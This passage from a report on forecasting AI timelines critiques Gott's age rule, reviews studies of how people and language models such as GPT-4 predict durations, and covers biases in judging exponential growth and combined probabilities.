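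Counting only a slowdown as the end of a trend helps Alexander's argument against people who say that AI will never reach some alarming level, since an acceleration would get it there sooner. But to be consistent, he would then have to measure the trend's age from the last slowdown, and he gives no date for one.

Even if the trend lasts, the forecaster still has to choose a rate. Over two more years, doubling every seven months would extend a 27-hour horizon to about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, while doubling every 3.6 months would extend it to about 2,700 hours, more than a working year.

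### Known limits on money and computing power

Caves would allow the rule only if the forecaster could identify no relevant length of time, and for AI there are several candidates. One comes from the cost of computing power. If training computation kept doubling every five to six months for seven more years, it would grow at least 16,000-fold. If computing kept getting cheaper at its average rate from 1956 to 2020, its price would fall about 16-fold in that time, so the cost of training the largest system would still rise about a thousandfold. A developer that spent $1 billion at the start would need $1 trillion at the end. It's hard to imagine this trend lasting as long as the rule's median without an extraordinary change in the economy.

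Better algorithms could keep capabilities growing after spending slows, so a limit on money doesn't set a date for the end of METR's trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. The essay estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year. In November 2026 it was still growing at about that rate, doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet arrived, but the forecast also covers 2027.

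Another possible limit is that AI might speed up research until experiments run short of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling of progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this view, because extra AI labour has already produced a large speed-up without hitting such a limit. He still thinks the limit could slow progress later.

These facts don't give a precise date, but a forecaster who knows them is no longer ignorant of the time scale. Alexander accepts this, so he offers the rule only to people who refuse to model AI at all. The evidence about money and computing power suggests that few people should refuse.

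### Two answers from one rule

Someone who does treat AI as a black box can apply the rule to the scaling trend, as Alexander does, and get a median of seven more years of rapid progress. They can also apply it to the absence of AGI. Counted from 1956, that absence has lasted 70 years, so the median forecast is that it will last another 70, until 2096. By the same rule, the chance that AGI arrives by 2033 is 7 ÷ 77, or 9%.

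The two forecasts can both be true, since AI might improve quickly for seven years without becoming AGI. But the rule gives an even chance that the scaling trend lasts until 2033, so if the chance of AGI by then is 9%, the chance of AGI given that the trend lasts is at most 18%. Someone who thinks seven more years at this pace would very probably produce AGI has to reject one of the forecasts.

The age rule gives no way to choose between these answers, because it treats a period without AGI and a period of rapid progress the same way. Averaging the answers doesn't help, because a forecaster would first have to decide how much weight to give each.

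There are reasonable arguments for preferring the scaling trend, such as Davidson's point that the early decades without AGI may be poor evidence because computing power was so scarce. There are also arguments against it, such as the gap between benchmark results and real work. All of these are claims about what AGI requires and how close current systems are to it, which the age rule doesn't consider. A forecaster who can't defend any such claim has no reason to prefer 2033 to 2096.

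## How people predict everyday quantities

Gott's rule gives the same forecast for everything of the same age, including a wall and a dog. Most people would give different forecasts for the two, because they have some idea of how long walls usually last and dogs usually live. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how accurate such ideas are. They gave students a single number about something familiar and asked them to guess the total.

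### One number, one guess

The 350 undergraduates answered a short survey in a booklet that also contained unrelated experiments. One question described a film that had earned $10 million so far and asked how much it would earn in total. Others asked students to predict the life span of an 18-year-old man and the length of a poem from which a friend had read out line 5. The survey asked for intuitions and told students not to make complicated calculations.

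A group of 208 students answered questions about film takings, poems, life spans, the reigns of pharaohs and marriages. The other 142 also answered questions about marriages, along with film lengths, time served in the US House of Representatives, baking times for cakes and time on hold to a telephone box office. For each quantity, each student saw one of five possible starting numbers, chosen at random.

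| Quantity | Numbers given | Real cases collected | Shape of the real totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings | $1, 6, 10, 40 or 100 million | 5,302 films | Power law |
| Poem lengths | Line 2, 5, 12, 32 or 67 | 1,000 poems | Power law |
| Life spans | 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96 years | A complete life table | Bell curve |
| Film lengths | 30, 60, 80, 95 or 110 minutes | 233 popular films | Bell curve |
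| Time in the House | 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 years | 2,150 members since 1945 | Erlang |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 1, 3, 7, 11 or 23 years | 126 pharaohs | Erlang |
| Cake baking times | 10, 20, 35, 50 or 70 minutes | 619 recipes | Irregular |
| Time on hold | 1, 3, 7, 11 or 23 minutes | None | Disputed |
| Marriages | 1, 3, 7, 11 or 23 years | None | Not used |

An Erlang distribution rises from zero to a peak and then falls exponentially, so very large totals are much rarer than under a power law. In 2003, Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the real figures from websites and used them to calculate what someone who knew each distribution perfectly should guess.

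### The best possible guess

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's ideal forecaster follows Bayes's rule. The prior is the real distribution of totals, such as the share of men who die at each age. The likelihood is the chance of coming across the thing at age *t* if it will last *T* years. They assumed, as Gott did, that the encounter is equally likely to happen at any moment of the thing's life, so the likelihood is 1/*T* if *T* is at least *t* and zero otherwise. The forecaster predicts the median of the posterior. How this prediction changes with *t* depends entirely on the shape of the prior.

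Life spans roughly follow a bell curve, with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The table shows the model's predictions from that curve at the five ages in the survey, alongside those of Gott's rule, under which the median total life span is always twice the present age.

| Age now | Best guess at life span | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 71 | 36 |
| 39 | 72 | 78 |
| 61 | 77 | 122 |
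| 83 | 91 | 166 |
| 96 | 101 | 192 |

With a bell-curve prior, the guess for a man's lifespan starts slightly below the mean of 75 because the likelihood favours shorter lives. The guess stays near 75 until his age approaches 75, and after that it is always a little above his age.

Film takings follow a power law, in which the prior is proportional to 1/*T*^γ. Most films make little and a few make a fortune. Multiplying by the likelihood and adding up everything above a value *x* gives:

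chance that the total exceeds *x* = (*t*/*x*)^γ

Setting this to one half gives a best guess of 2^(1/γ) × *t*, so the forecaster multiplies the takings so far by a fixed number. For the power law that best fits real films, the multiple is about 1.5. A film that has made $6 million should end up with about $9 million, and one that has made $40 million with about $60 million. When γ is larger, blockbusters are rarer and the multiple is smaller. When γ is 1, the multiple is 2, which is Gott's rule.

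Predicting a person's life span by multiplying their current age by a fixed number makes no sense. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that multiplying by 1.5 gives a predicted life span of 15 years for a 10-year-old girl and 112 years for her 75-year-old grandfather.

With an Erlang prior, the forecaster adds a constant to the time elapsed so far, *t*. This prior is proportional to *T* × e^(−*T*/β), where *T* is the total duration and β sets the time scale. The likelihood of 1/*T* cancels the factor of *T*, leaving an exponential distribution whose median is *t* + β × ln 2, or about *t* + 0.69β. For the real pharaohs, β is about 9.34 years, so the best guess is 6.5 more years, however long the pharaoh has already reigned. The predicted total reign is 7.5 years for a pharaoh in his first year and 29.5 years for one in his 23rd.

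These guesses are the best possible only if the likelihood is right, and Caves's objection to Gott's derivation also applies to that likelihood. His correction would raise the guesses in the life-span table by less than four years, but it would raise the multiple for films from 1.5 to more than 2. The correction is appropriate if a person's chance of hearing about a film is proportional to what the film will eventually make, which is unclear from the survey question.

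### How close the students came

Griffiths and Tenenbaum discarded answers that weren't numbers or that were lower than the starting number in the question. For each quantity with real data, this left between 126 and 197 answers, or roughly 25 to 40 per starting number. They then compared the students' median answer with the model's.

The students' median answers could not be distinguished from the model's predictions for life spans, film lengths, film takings, poem lengths and time in the House. Those predictions all came from the real data, and the model was not adjusted to fit the students' answers. The answers about cake baking times were also close, even though these times follow an irregular distribution that no simple formula describes. The answers about pharaohs had the right form but were too high.

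Each median came from so few people that small errors could have gone unnoticed. But the three shapes imply such different patterns of answers that even rough measurements are enough to distinguish them. For example, doubling every number would not have matched the life-span data, nor would always answering with an average have matched the film takings.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum presented this as evidence against the view, associated with Kahneman and Tversky, that people ignore prior probabilities and rely on error-prone shortcuts. The two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the students, unlike Kahneman and Tversky's planners, had no details to distract them. They knew one number about a stranger or a film, so they had to rely mostly on what they knew about people and films in general.

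The answers about marriage could not be analysed in the same way, because 52% of the students said an acquaintance's marriage would last "forever". That made the median answer "forever", and the model works only with numbers. The students' answer was reasonable, since about that share of marriages don't end in divorce.

For time on hold, there were usable answers but no agreed distribution to compare them with. Traditional models of queues imply that very long waits are exponentially rare, while some more recent studies had found power laws. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore worked backwards from the answers to the prior that would best explain them. Of the three shapes they tried, a power law with γ = 2.43 fitted best. Under this prior, the predicted total wait is 2^(1/2.43), or 1.33, times the time already spent on hold, so someone who has held for 3 minutes expects to wait 4 in total,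 and someone who has held for 23 expects to wait about 31.

This fit shows what the students seem to have believed, but it doesn't test whether they were right. It is also less secure than the other results. The paper reports 158 usable answers about time on hold from a group of 142 students, so one of those figures must be wrong. Tauber and Steyvers later asked 25 students the same question in *Inferring Subjective Prior Knowledge* (2013) and found that an Erlang prior explained the answers better. People with that prior would expect the same additional wait whether they had been on hold for one minute or 23. They could not tell whether the difference came from their method or from their students.

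### Checking individuals

Each student in the original survey gave only one answer about each quantity, so the match with the real data held only for the group's answers. Critics asked whether any single student knew the distributions. *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) tested this with 35 people in Australia and Louisiana, who each made 20 linked predictions about eight of the same quantities.

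Researchers have measured people's priors with a procedure called iterated learning, which turns each answer into the next question. Suppose someone predicts that a man of 39 will live to 78. The next question about life spans gives an age drawn at random between 0 and 78, and the answer sets the range for the question after that. If a person draws each answer from their posterior, the answers will eventually be distributed like their prior, whatever the first question was. The experimenter can then infer the prior without asking about it directly.

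Within four predictions, the chains no longer depended on their starting points. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the percentiles of the later answers with those the Bayesian model predicted and found an average r² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It ranged from 0.79 for film lengths to 0.99 for film takings. Comparing percentiles is a lenient test, because both lists run from smallest to largest and will correlate well even if the details differ. For film takings, for instance, people's answers were spread differently from the real totals. The way each person's answers changed with the number in the question is stronger evidence of individual knowledge, because someone relying on a couple of remembered cases would not have produced that pattern after so many rounds.

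Tauber and Steyvers also asked each of their students all five versions of every question. They used the answers to choose between a bell curve, an Erlang distribution and a power law as the form of the students' priors, without assuming that those priors matched the real world. For the six quantities with real data, the inferred priors had much the same shapes as the real distributions, though the priors for life spans, film lengths and pharaohs' reigns were slightly too high.

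People also seem to know when more evidence should change their guess. If a friend reads out three lines picked at random from a poem and none comes after line 30, the poem is probably not 300 lines long, because three random lines would rarely all fall in its first tenth. But seeing the same line three times gives no more evidence than seeing it once. In *Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2011) ran five more experiments on such problems and found that people combined their priors with the observations largely as Bayes's rule requires. Participants treated several dependent observations roughly as one.

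The model leaves out other kinds of evidence, which people use when they can get it. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, studied 401 forecasts by 39 people on Metaculus about when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak in Virginia. The forecasters moved their predicted peak earlier while cases were rising fastest. Someone who understands epidemics might do the same, because a fast-spreading virus runs out of people to infect sooner. Orr treats the finding as provisional.

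### Where the accuracy comes from

Griffiths and Tenenbaum also calculated what the students would have answered if they had used Gott's scale-free prior for every quantity, and those answers did not match the students' actual predictions. The students behaved as if they had a different prior for each quantity, with the right shape and usually the right scale.

The students could have learned these priors from experience. By the time they took the survey, they had heard the ages at which many people had died and had watched many films to the end. Someone who has seen hundreds of completed cases has much the same kind of evidence as Flyvbjerg had from his 172 roads, though they may never have counted the cases. Errors and disagreements were largest for the pharaohs' reigns, which few students knew much about.

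Tauber and Steyvers also asked their students to predict something without precedent, the life span of a man they imagined meeting in 2075, after great advances in medicine. The inferred prior had a similar shape to the one for present-day life spans, but its average was higher, at 105 years. The students apparently started from the present-day distribution and shifted it according to how much they expected medicine to improve. This was a sensible method, but nobody can yet check whether the average is right.

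A forecaster can assume a distribution for the 70-year wait for AGI in the same way, but there are no completed waits to show which distribution is right. Davidson's median of 75 years for ambitious technologies happens to equal the mean life span in the students' problem. If such projects follow the same bell curve as human lives, AGI would be expected in about 12 more years, around 2038. The multiple for film takings would give 2061, and Gott's rule would give 2096.

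## Where everyday accuracy breaks down

The students in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's survey guessed well about things they had come across many times, such as films and deaths. Forecasters have no such experience of AGI, so the students' mistakes are a better guide to what to expect from forecasts of AGI. The clearest mistake was about the pharaohs.

### The right shape at the wrong scale

The students' predictions of how long pharaohs would reign correctly followed the pattern of an Erlang distribution, but they were too high. To find out why, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned. The median answer was 30 years, which corresponds to an Erlang distribution with a β of 17.9. The real reigns have a β of about 9.34 and a median of about 16 years. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum used 17.9 in their model, its predictions closely matched the original answers.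 The students were in effect adding 12.4 years to the time a pharaoh had already reigned, when they should have added 6.5.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned by analogy. They knew roughly how long modern monarchs reign and that death usually ends a reign, and assumed much the same was true in Egypt. They probably also knew that ancient people died younger, but not how much younger, so they lowered the modern figure by too little.

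Students could have corrected this mistake in every answer by learning one fact, that half of all pharaohs reigned for less than 16 years. That fact would not have been enough for someone who had the shape of the distribution wrong. If they treated reigns like film takings and multiplied the years so far by 1.5, they would predict a total of 1.5 years for a pharaoh in his first year, when the best guess is 7.5, and 34.5 years for one in his 23rd, when the best guess is 29.5. Because the first prediction is too low and the second too high, no other multiple can fix both. To find the right shape, they would need to know the lengths of a good number of completed reigns.

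Forecasters who compare AGI with earlier ambitious technologies are also adjusting an analogy, but they know neither the shape nor the typical wait.

### Two remembered cases

The students' accuracy may also have come from combining their answers, as Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) argued in *The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* Each student answered only one question about each quantity, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared their model with the median answers. Combining guesses can produce an estimate more accurate than most of the guesses themselves. In 1906 the scientist Francis Galton collected guesses about the weight of an ox from visitors to a livestock show. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, though probably few of the visitors came that close.

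Mozer and colleagues proposed that each person remembers just two cases. Someone who remembers men who died at 40 and 80, and is asked to predict the lifespan of a man who is now 50, discards the first case because the man has already lived past 40, and answers 80. If both remembered cases are still possible, the person answers with the smaller. If neither is, the person adds 30% to the number in the question.

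They then simulated the survey with as many imaginary students as real ones, giving each imaginary student two cases drawn at random. The table compares this model's errors with the Bayesian model's. An error of 0 means a perfect match with the students' median answers, and an error of 1 is the error from always answering with the average of those medians.

| Quantity | Error of the Bayesian model | Error of the two-case model |
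|---|---|---|
| Cake baking times | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Time in the House | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Film takings | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Film lengths | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Poem lengths | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Time on hold | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Life spans | 0.26 | 1.25 |

The two-case model did better for six of the eight quantities, but the difference was large only for cakes. For film lengths, neither model did better than the average. The results for pharaohs and time on hold are weaker evidence than the rest, because both models used distributions that Griffiths and Tenenbaum had worked out from students' own answers.

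The model failed badly on life spans because few simulated students remembered anyone who had lived past 96. For a man of that age, most of them added 30% and predicted that he would live to almost 125. Mozer and colleagues pointed out that real people know this is implausible. Cutting the addition to 3% reduced the model's error to 0.19, below that of the Bayesian model.

If they are right, the accuracy comes from combining many people's guesses. The 197 students who answered about life spans would have remembered nearly 400 deaths between them, enough to show the shape of the distribution, even though no individual knew it. Averaging guesses would therefore help with familiar quantities, but not much with AGI, because nobody remembers any completed cases to pool.

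### Asking the same person again

Lewandowsky and colleagues tested the two-case model with iterated learning, in which each answer sets the range for the next question. The answers reveal a person's prior because it is the only distribution the procedure leaves unchanged. Suppose someone's last answer was a random draw from their prior over life spans. The experimenter picks the next age at random below that answer, so the life span and age are paired as the person's own model assumes. A new life span drawn from the posterior for that age is therefore also a random draw from the prior.

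By contrast, a person who remembers only two cases would probably soon give the same answer every time. Suppose they remember men who died at 70 and 89, and the first question is about a man of 83. They answer 89. The next age falls between 0 and 89, and there is a 79% chance that it is no higher than 70, in which case they answer 70. Every later age must then be 70 or less, so they keep answering 70. When Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated this, the answers had become constant after ten questions in at least 94% of runs for five of the six quantities, and in 77% of runs for film takings.

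In the last ten questions about film takings, the 35 real participants' predictions rose by an average of 86 cents for each extra dollar in the question, and only one person's predictions failed to rise. The figures for pharaohs and poems were similar. Predictions rose much less for life spans and film lengths, as they should, because these quantities follow a bell curve and most of the questions fell below the mean. For film lengths, 16 people's predictions were flat or falling, so this quantity gives little evidence for choosing between the two theories. The two-case model matched the overall spread of answers slightly better than the Bayesian model did for poems and life spans, but much worse for the other four quantities.

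Lewandowsky and colleagues also objected to cutting the addition from 30% to 3% for life spans. Knowing that 3% is sensible for a man of 96 requires knowing a good deal about how long people live, knowledge that the two-case model was meant to do without. The model also gets worse as people learn more. Someone who remembered thousands of deaths would nearly always know of one just above the age in the question, and so would predict death soon after that age, whatever the age was.

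This convincingly answers the claim that individuals remember only two cases, but it doesn't show that they do Bayesian calculations. Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that people could produce the same results by storing many cases in memory, recalling a few afresh for each question, and giving less weight to the longer ones. Either way, people would need to have encountered many completed cases.

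The experiment also can't separate a person's prior from the way they turn it into an answer. Tauber and Steyvers dealt with part of this problem by inferring their students' priors without assuming that the priors were accurate, but their method still assumes that each answer is a random draw from a posterior. For film takings and time in the House, the inferred priors led to higher predictions than the real figures did. They also found no sign that the students allowed for deaths in infancy, probably because the youngest man in the questions was 18. Their analysis pooled all the students' answers, so it can't show whether individual students have the knowledge.

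### What the best guess should have been

Griffiths and Tenenbaum judged how well the students guessed by comparing their answers with the best possible guess. They calculated that guess by assuming that the number in the question was equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the total, which is false for two of their quantities.

One question described a friend reading out her favourite line of a poem. In an online collection of readers' favourite passages, most are first or last lines, and last lines are about twice as common as first lines. If the favourite is usually a last line, a favourite that is line 12 probably comes from a 12-line poem. Predictions that account for this differ considerably from those the students seemed to match.

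Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million in its first three days, so nobody heard that it had made $10 million so far. At any time, most films in cinemas have already earned most of what they will. By this reasoning, someone who hears about one of them should multiply its takings by less than Griffiths and Tenenbaum's 1.5, and the students, who multiplied by about 1.5, guessed too high. Caves's correction gives more weight to long-lasting things, which raises the multiple. So the students' answers could be too high, too low or about right, depending on how we assume someone comes to hear about the film.

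Griffiths and Tenenbaum's plots also made the match look closer than it was, because they showed the predicted total, part of which the question had already given away. Anyone told that a line is the fifth in a poem knows that the poem has at least five lines. If the best guess for a man of 96 is 101 and someone answers 106, the error is 5% of the total, but the answer gives him twice as many remaining years as it should. When one plots only the remaining lines of a poem, the model still predicts the students' answers with some success, but the gaps are easy to see.

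Griffiths and Tenenbaum inferred a power law with γ = 2.43 from people's answers about time on hold. It gives a best guess for the total wait of 2^(1/2.43), or 1.33, times the wait so far, assuming that the caller observes the wait at a random moment. But callers are there from the start, and every wait longer than three minutes passes the three-minute mark. By Caves's argument about things of known age, reaching that mark only rules out shorter waits, and the best guess becomes 2^(1/1.43), or 1.62, times the wait so far.

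| Time on hold so far | Best guess at total, random moment | Best guess at total, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| 11 minutes | 14.6 minutes | 17.9 minutes |
| 23 minutes | 30.6 minutes | 37.3 minutes |

The corrected figures are this report's own calculation. If the prior with γ = 2.43 is right, the students were too optimistic about getting through. If the students were guessing sensibly, their prior must have had a γ of 3.43, which makes long waits much rarer. A wait that has reached any given length has a 37% chance of reaching twice that length under the first prior and a 19% chance under the second. The students' answers alone aren't enough to determine which prior they had.

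How accurate people seem also depends on which questions researchers ask. Researchers have reported that people predict very accurately whether a tower of blocks will fall, as if they understood Newton's laws and made errors only in judging where the blocks were. But when asked where a rock will go if someone swinging it on a string lets go, most people say it will follow a curve, though it will fly off in a straight line. Many people also misjudge which way a balance will tip because they count the weights and ignore their distance from the middle, though the physics is the same as for the tower. The tower results alone would therefore give too high an opinion of human intuition. Researchers who look for questions that people answer well will find some, so accuracy on the survey's nine quantities doesn't show how people would do on a tenth. Forecasts of AI rely on at least two kinds of judgement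 that people have been shown to make badly.

### Exponential growth

Forecasters of AI often have to extrapolate quantities that double at regular intervals. Willem Wagenaar and other psychologists found in the 1970s that people greatly underestimate such growth. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, people tend to treat exponential growth as linear, even if they have an advanced education in mathematics. Many non-experts also overestimate how well they can judge it.

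In an experiment described in *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many cases of an infectious disease there would be if it spread at a given speed. Some heard the speed as a daily growth rate and others as a doubling time. The correct answers are the numbers that 974 cases would grow to in 30 days.

| Speed of spread | Correct number of cases | Median guess | Share of people who showed the bias |
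|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

At 26% a day the disease grows about a thousandfold in a month, but the median guess was a 15-fold increase, which would be nearly right for growth of 9% a day. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, as if the growth were linear, gives about 8,600 cases, so most people allowed for some acceleration, but far too little. They did even worse when asked how many cases would be avoided by slowing the spread from 26% to 9% a day. The median guess was 8,600, and the correct answer is 986,330.

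People make the same mistake about growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. Their average estimates lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Graphs were common in the news, but *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports that the public and government officials misjudged the growth and underestimated the danger.

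METR publishes its results as doubling times, the form that produced the smaller errors in the experiment, but the errors could still be very large. The latest doubling added about 13.5 hours to METR's horizon, bringing it to 27 hours. Someone who expects it to keep growing by 13.5 hours every 3.6 months will forecast about 117 hours in two years, while continued doubling would give about 2,700.

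Not every low forecast of AI progress reflects this bias. The people in the disease experiment knew how fast the cases were growing, so a guess of 15,000 was an arithmetic mistake. Someone who makes a low forecast from METR's trend because they expect it to slow down is making a judgement about the world, and may be right. Other people can easily confuse the two, but a forecaster can distinguish them by calculating where the trend would lead if it continued, then saying how far short of that they expect it to fall, and why.

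### Probabilities that don't fit together

The survey covered things that happen all the time, whereas Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked about things that could happen only once, such as Obama's re-election. For each of 16 pairs of events, 39 people recruited online estimated the chance of each event and the chance of both.

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Kahneman and Tversky had already shown that people break this rule, using an imaginary woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. People thought that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Critics replied that the description was designed to mislead. Khemlani and colleagues used real possibilities and gave no descriptions. These are some of the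 average estimates:

| First event | Second event | First | Second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US opens its borders to everyone | English becomes the official US language | 15% | 46% | 26% |
| US companies focus their advertising on the web | The *New York Times* becomes more profitable | 69% | 41% | 42% |
| The US economy improves significantly next year | Obama wins re-election in 2012 | 36% | 55% | 38% |
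| Terrorists use a nuclear weapon within ten years | Terrorism declines substantially within ten years | 39% | 27% | 26% |
| Someone finds intelligent alien life within ten years | Governments spend more on contacting aliens | 20% | 18% | 17% |

In nine of the 16 pairs, the average estimate for both events happening was higher than the average for the less likely event alone. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, and an average can break this rule only if some individuals broke it. In the first row, the estimates imply that the chance of open borders without English as the official language is 15% minus 26%, or −11%.

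Khemlani and colleagues explain this with a theory in which people first form a rough sense of how likely each event is, without using numbers. They then settle on a point somewhere between the two and turn it into a percentage. In five of the 16 pairs, the average estimate that both events would happen was within two points of the midpoint between the separate estimates. In others it was close to the lower estimate, or below it, as the rules of probability require.

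In a second experiment, 18 people chose from seven phrases, ranging from "impossible" to "certain", instead of giving a number. They still broke the rules. The theory predicted they would do this less often with phrases, but part of any improvement would come from having fewer options. In a simulation, about 40% of sets of random answers were consistent on a seven-point scale, compared with 33% on a scale from 0 to 100.

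Some estimates obey the rule but still make no sense together. In the fourth row of the table, the chance of both events is lower than the chance of either one. But the estimates put the chance that terrorism declines at 27%, and the chance that it declines and terrorists also use a nuclear weapon at 26%, which leaves a 1% chance of a decline without a nuclear attack. Under Bayes's rule, someone with these beliefs who learned that terrorism had declined should become 96% sure that there had been a nuclear attack.

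The estimates were also high. The lowest average among the 32 separate events was 15%, for open borders. People gave Honda a 19% chance of going bankrupt in 2012 and Ford a 23% chance of doing so by the end of 2013, and neither did. A few very high answers could have pulled up the averages, so the typical person may have been more sceptical. But the results suggest that a survey of the general public would produce a sizeable probability for almost any unprecedented event, including an AI catastrophe, whatever the evidence for it.

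A forecast of catastrophe from AGI combines at least two events, since someone has to build AGI first. Suppose a person gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 and gives some related event, such as a major treaty on AI, a 40% chance by the same date. Averaging these would put the chance of both at 24%, but it can't be higher than the 8% chance of AGI. A forecaster can catch such mistakes by writing down the probabilities of both events, only the first, only the second and neither. The four should add up to 100%, and none should be negative.

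## The priors of language models

A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, which includes far more lifespans, film takings and opinions about the future than any person could remember. If researchers could recover the priors behind a model's answers, they might get estimates even for events that have never happened. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, so the results are out of date, but the method and its problems are still relevant.

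### Each answer becomes the next question

Zhu and Griffiths used iterated learning, as Lewandowsky and colleagues had done with people. A program put the questions to GPT-4 and used each answer to set the next question. It ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each from random starting points. Zhu and Griffiths set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 1 so that it would not always give the most likely answer. They treated the 100 final answers as draws from GPT-4's prior.

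The procedure works only if each answer is a random draw from a posterior, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledged. They therefore began with six everyday quantities for which Lewandowsky and colleagues had already measured human priors. The chains settled within 2 to 11 rounds, depending on the quantity. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's for all six, though Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the distributions by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

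GPT-4 differed most clearly from people on how long pharaohs reigned. People overestimate the reigns, and GPT-4's answers were closer to the real figures. This is unsurprising, since lists of pharaohs and their dates are easy to find in print, and a model trained on them has something like the record of completed reigns that the students lacked.

### Superhuman AI in 2042

Zhu and Griffiths then studied events with no completed cases. GPT-4 usually declined to predict these events when asked directly, so they chose three that could be split into two stages. They gave GPT-4 a year in which the first stage was complete and asked when the second would be.

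| Event | Earlier stage given in the question | Median year | Rounds before the answers settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Human-level AI | 2042 | 5 |
| Zero carbon emissions | Most energy is renewable | 2045 | 5 |
| A colony on Mars | A colony on the Moon | 2050 | 9 |

After each answer, the program drew the next first-stage year at random between 2024 and the year GPT-4 had just given. Zhu and Griffiths chose this uniform likelihood to assume as little as possible about how the two stages are related. It is still a strong assumption, because it means that if superhuman AI arrives in 2042, human-level AI is equally likely to have arrived in any year from 2024 to 2042. The chain would not return the prior of a forecaster who expects superhuman AI to follow human-level AI quickly.

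A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose GPT-4's answers reflected no estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, and it just added ten years to whatever year the question gave. For 2100 it would answer 2110. The program would then draw a year between 2024 and 2110, on average 2067, and the next answer would be about 2077. Each round halves the average distance from 2024 and then adds ten years, so the answers settle at an average of 2044, with a median of about 2043. Adding nine and a half years instead of ten gives a median of 2042, the published figure, and adding about 14 gives 2050, the figure for Mars.

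This doesn't prove that GPT-4 answered in this way, but the medians are consistent with it. Checking how the answers changed with the year in the question might not settle it, because a forecaster with an Erlang prior also adds a constant, as the students did for the pharaohs. If GPT-4 did follow such a rule, the 2042 figure depends on how many years it assumed between human-level and superhuman AI, and on the year the program counted from. If the program had counted from 2030, the ten-year rule would have given 2049.

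The other limit in the design, a ceiling of 2200 on the year in the opening question, did less harm. Under the ten-year rule, its effect would halve each round and almost vanish by the twelfth. A more serious problem is that every answer was a year, which left no way to answer "never", whereas Davidson gave 10% of his starting weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The questions also assumed that human-level AI had arrived. So 2042 is not the year by which GPT-4 gave superhuman AI an even chance overall, and it can't be compared directly with Davidson's 8% for AGI by 2036.

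### A false prior for coins

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found that the procedure can produce a prior even when the model has none. Zhu and Griffiths had also given GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked how many heads to expect in the next 100. After 12 rounds, most of the answers were close to 0 or 100, which would suggest a prior in which nearly every coin lands the same way every time.

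Cui and Yu offered a simpler explanation. If a model does no sampling and just scales up what it sees, 7 heads in 10 always gives an answer of 70 in 100. The program then simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. It might get 8 heads, which gives an answer of 80, or 6, which gives 60. The answers drift at random until a round produces ten heads or none, and from then on they can't change. If the chains start from 7 heads, 70% of them will end at all heads and 30% at all tails. The procedure alone would therefore produce what looks like a belief in extremely biased coins.

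They started the chains from different places to test for a real prior, which should appear regardless of the starting point. GPT-4o mini failed this test, and its results matched the scaling-up rule. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, apparently because it scaled up but avoided predicting zero. Two Claude models passed, and their answers centred on a fair coin, a much more sensible prior than the one Zhu and Griffiths had found in GPT-4. On life expectancy, every model Cui and Yu tested reached much the same distribution from every starting point.

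That result supports the findings on everyday quantities, but passing the test doesn't prove that a model is sampling from a posterior. A model that always gave the best single guess for each age, using Griffiths and Tenenbaum's bell curve for life spans, would also pass, because its chains would end up in the same place wherever they started. Yet nearly all its answers would fall between about 70 and 85, while only about a third of the men in that bell curve die at those ages. The ten-year rule for superhuman AI would pass too, so varying the start can expose some false priors but not the one that matters most for the 2042 estimate.

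### The world or the writing about it

Zhu and Griffiths suggested using the priors of language models as stand-ins for human ones, which could save researchers the cost of a survey. On this reading, even if the procedure worked perfectly, 2042 would be an estimate of what people believed about superhuman AI, or at least of what people who write about it believed. Zhu and Griffiths compared it with a 2023 survey of AI experts, in which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. In the same survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

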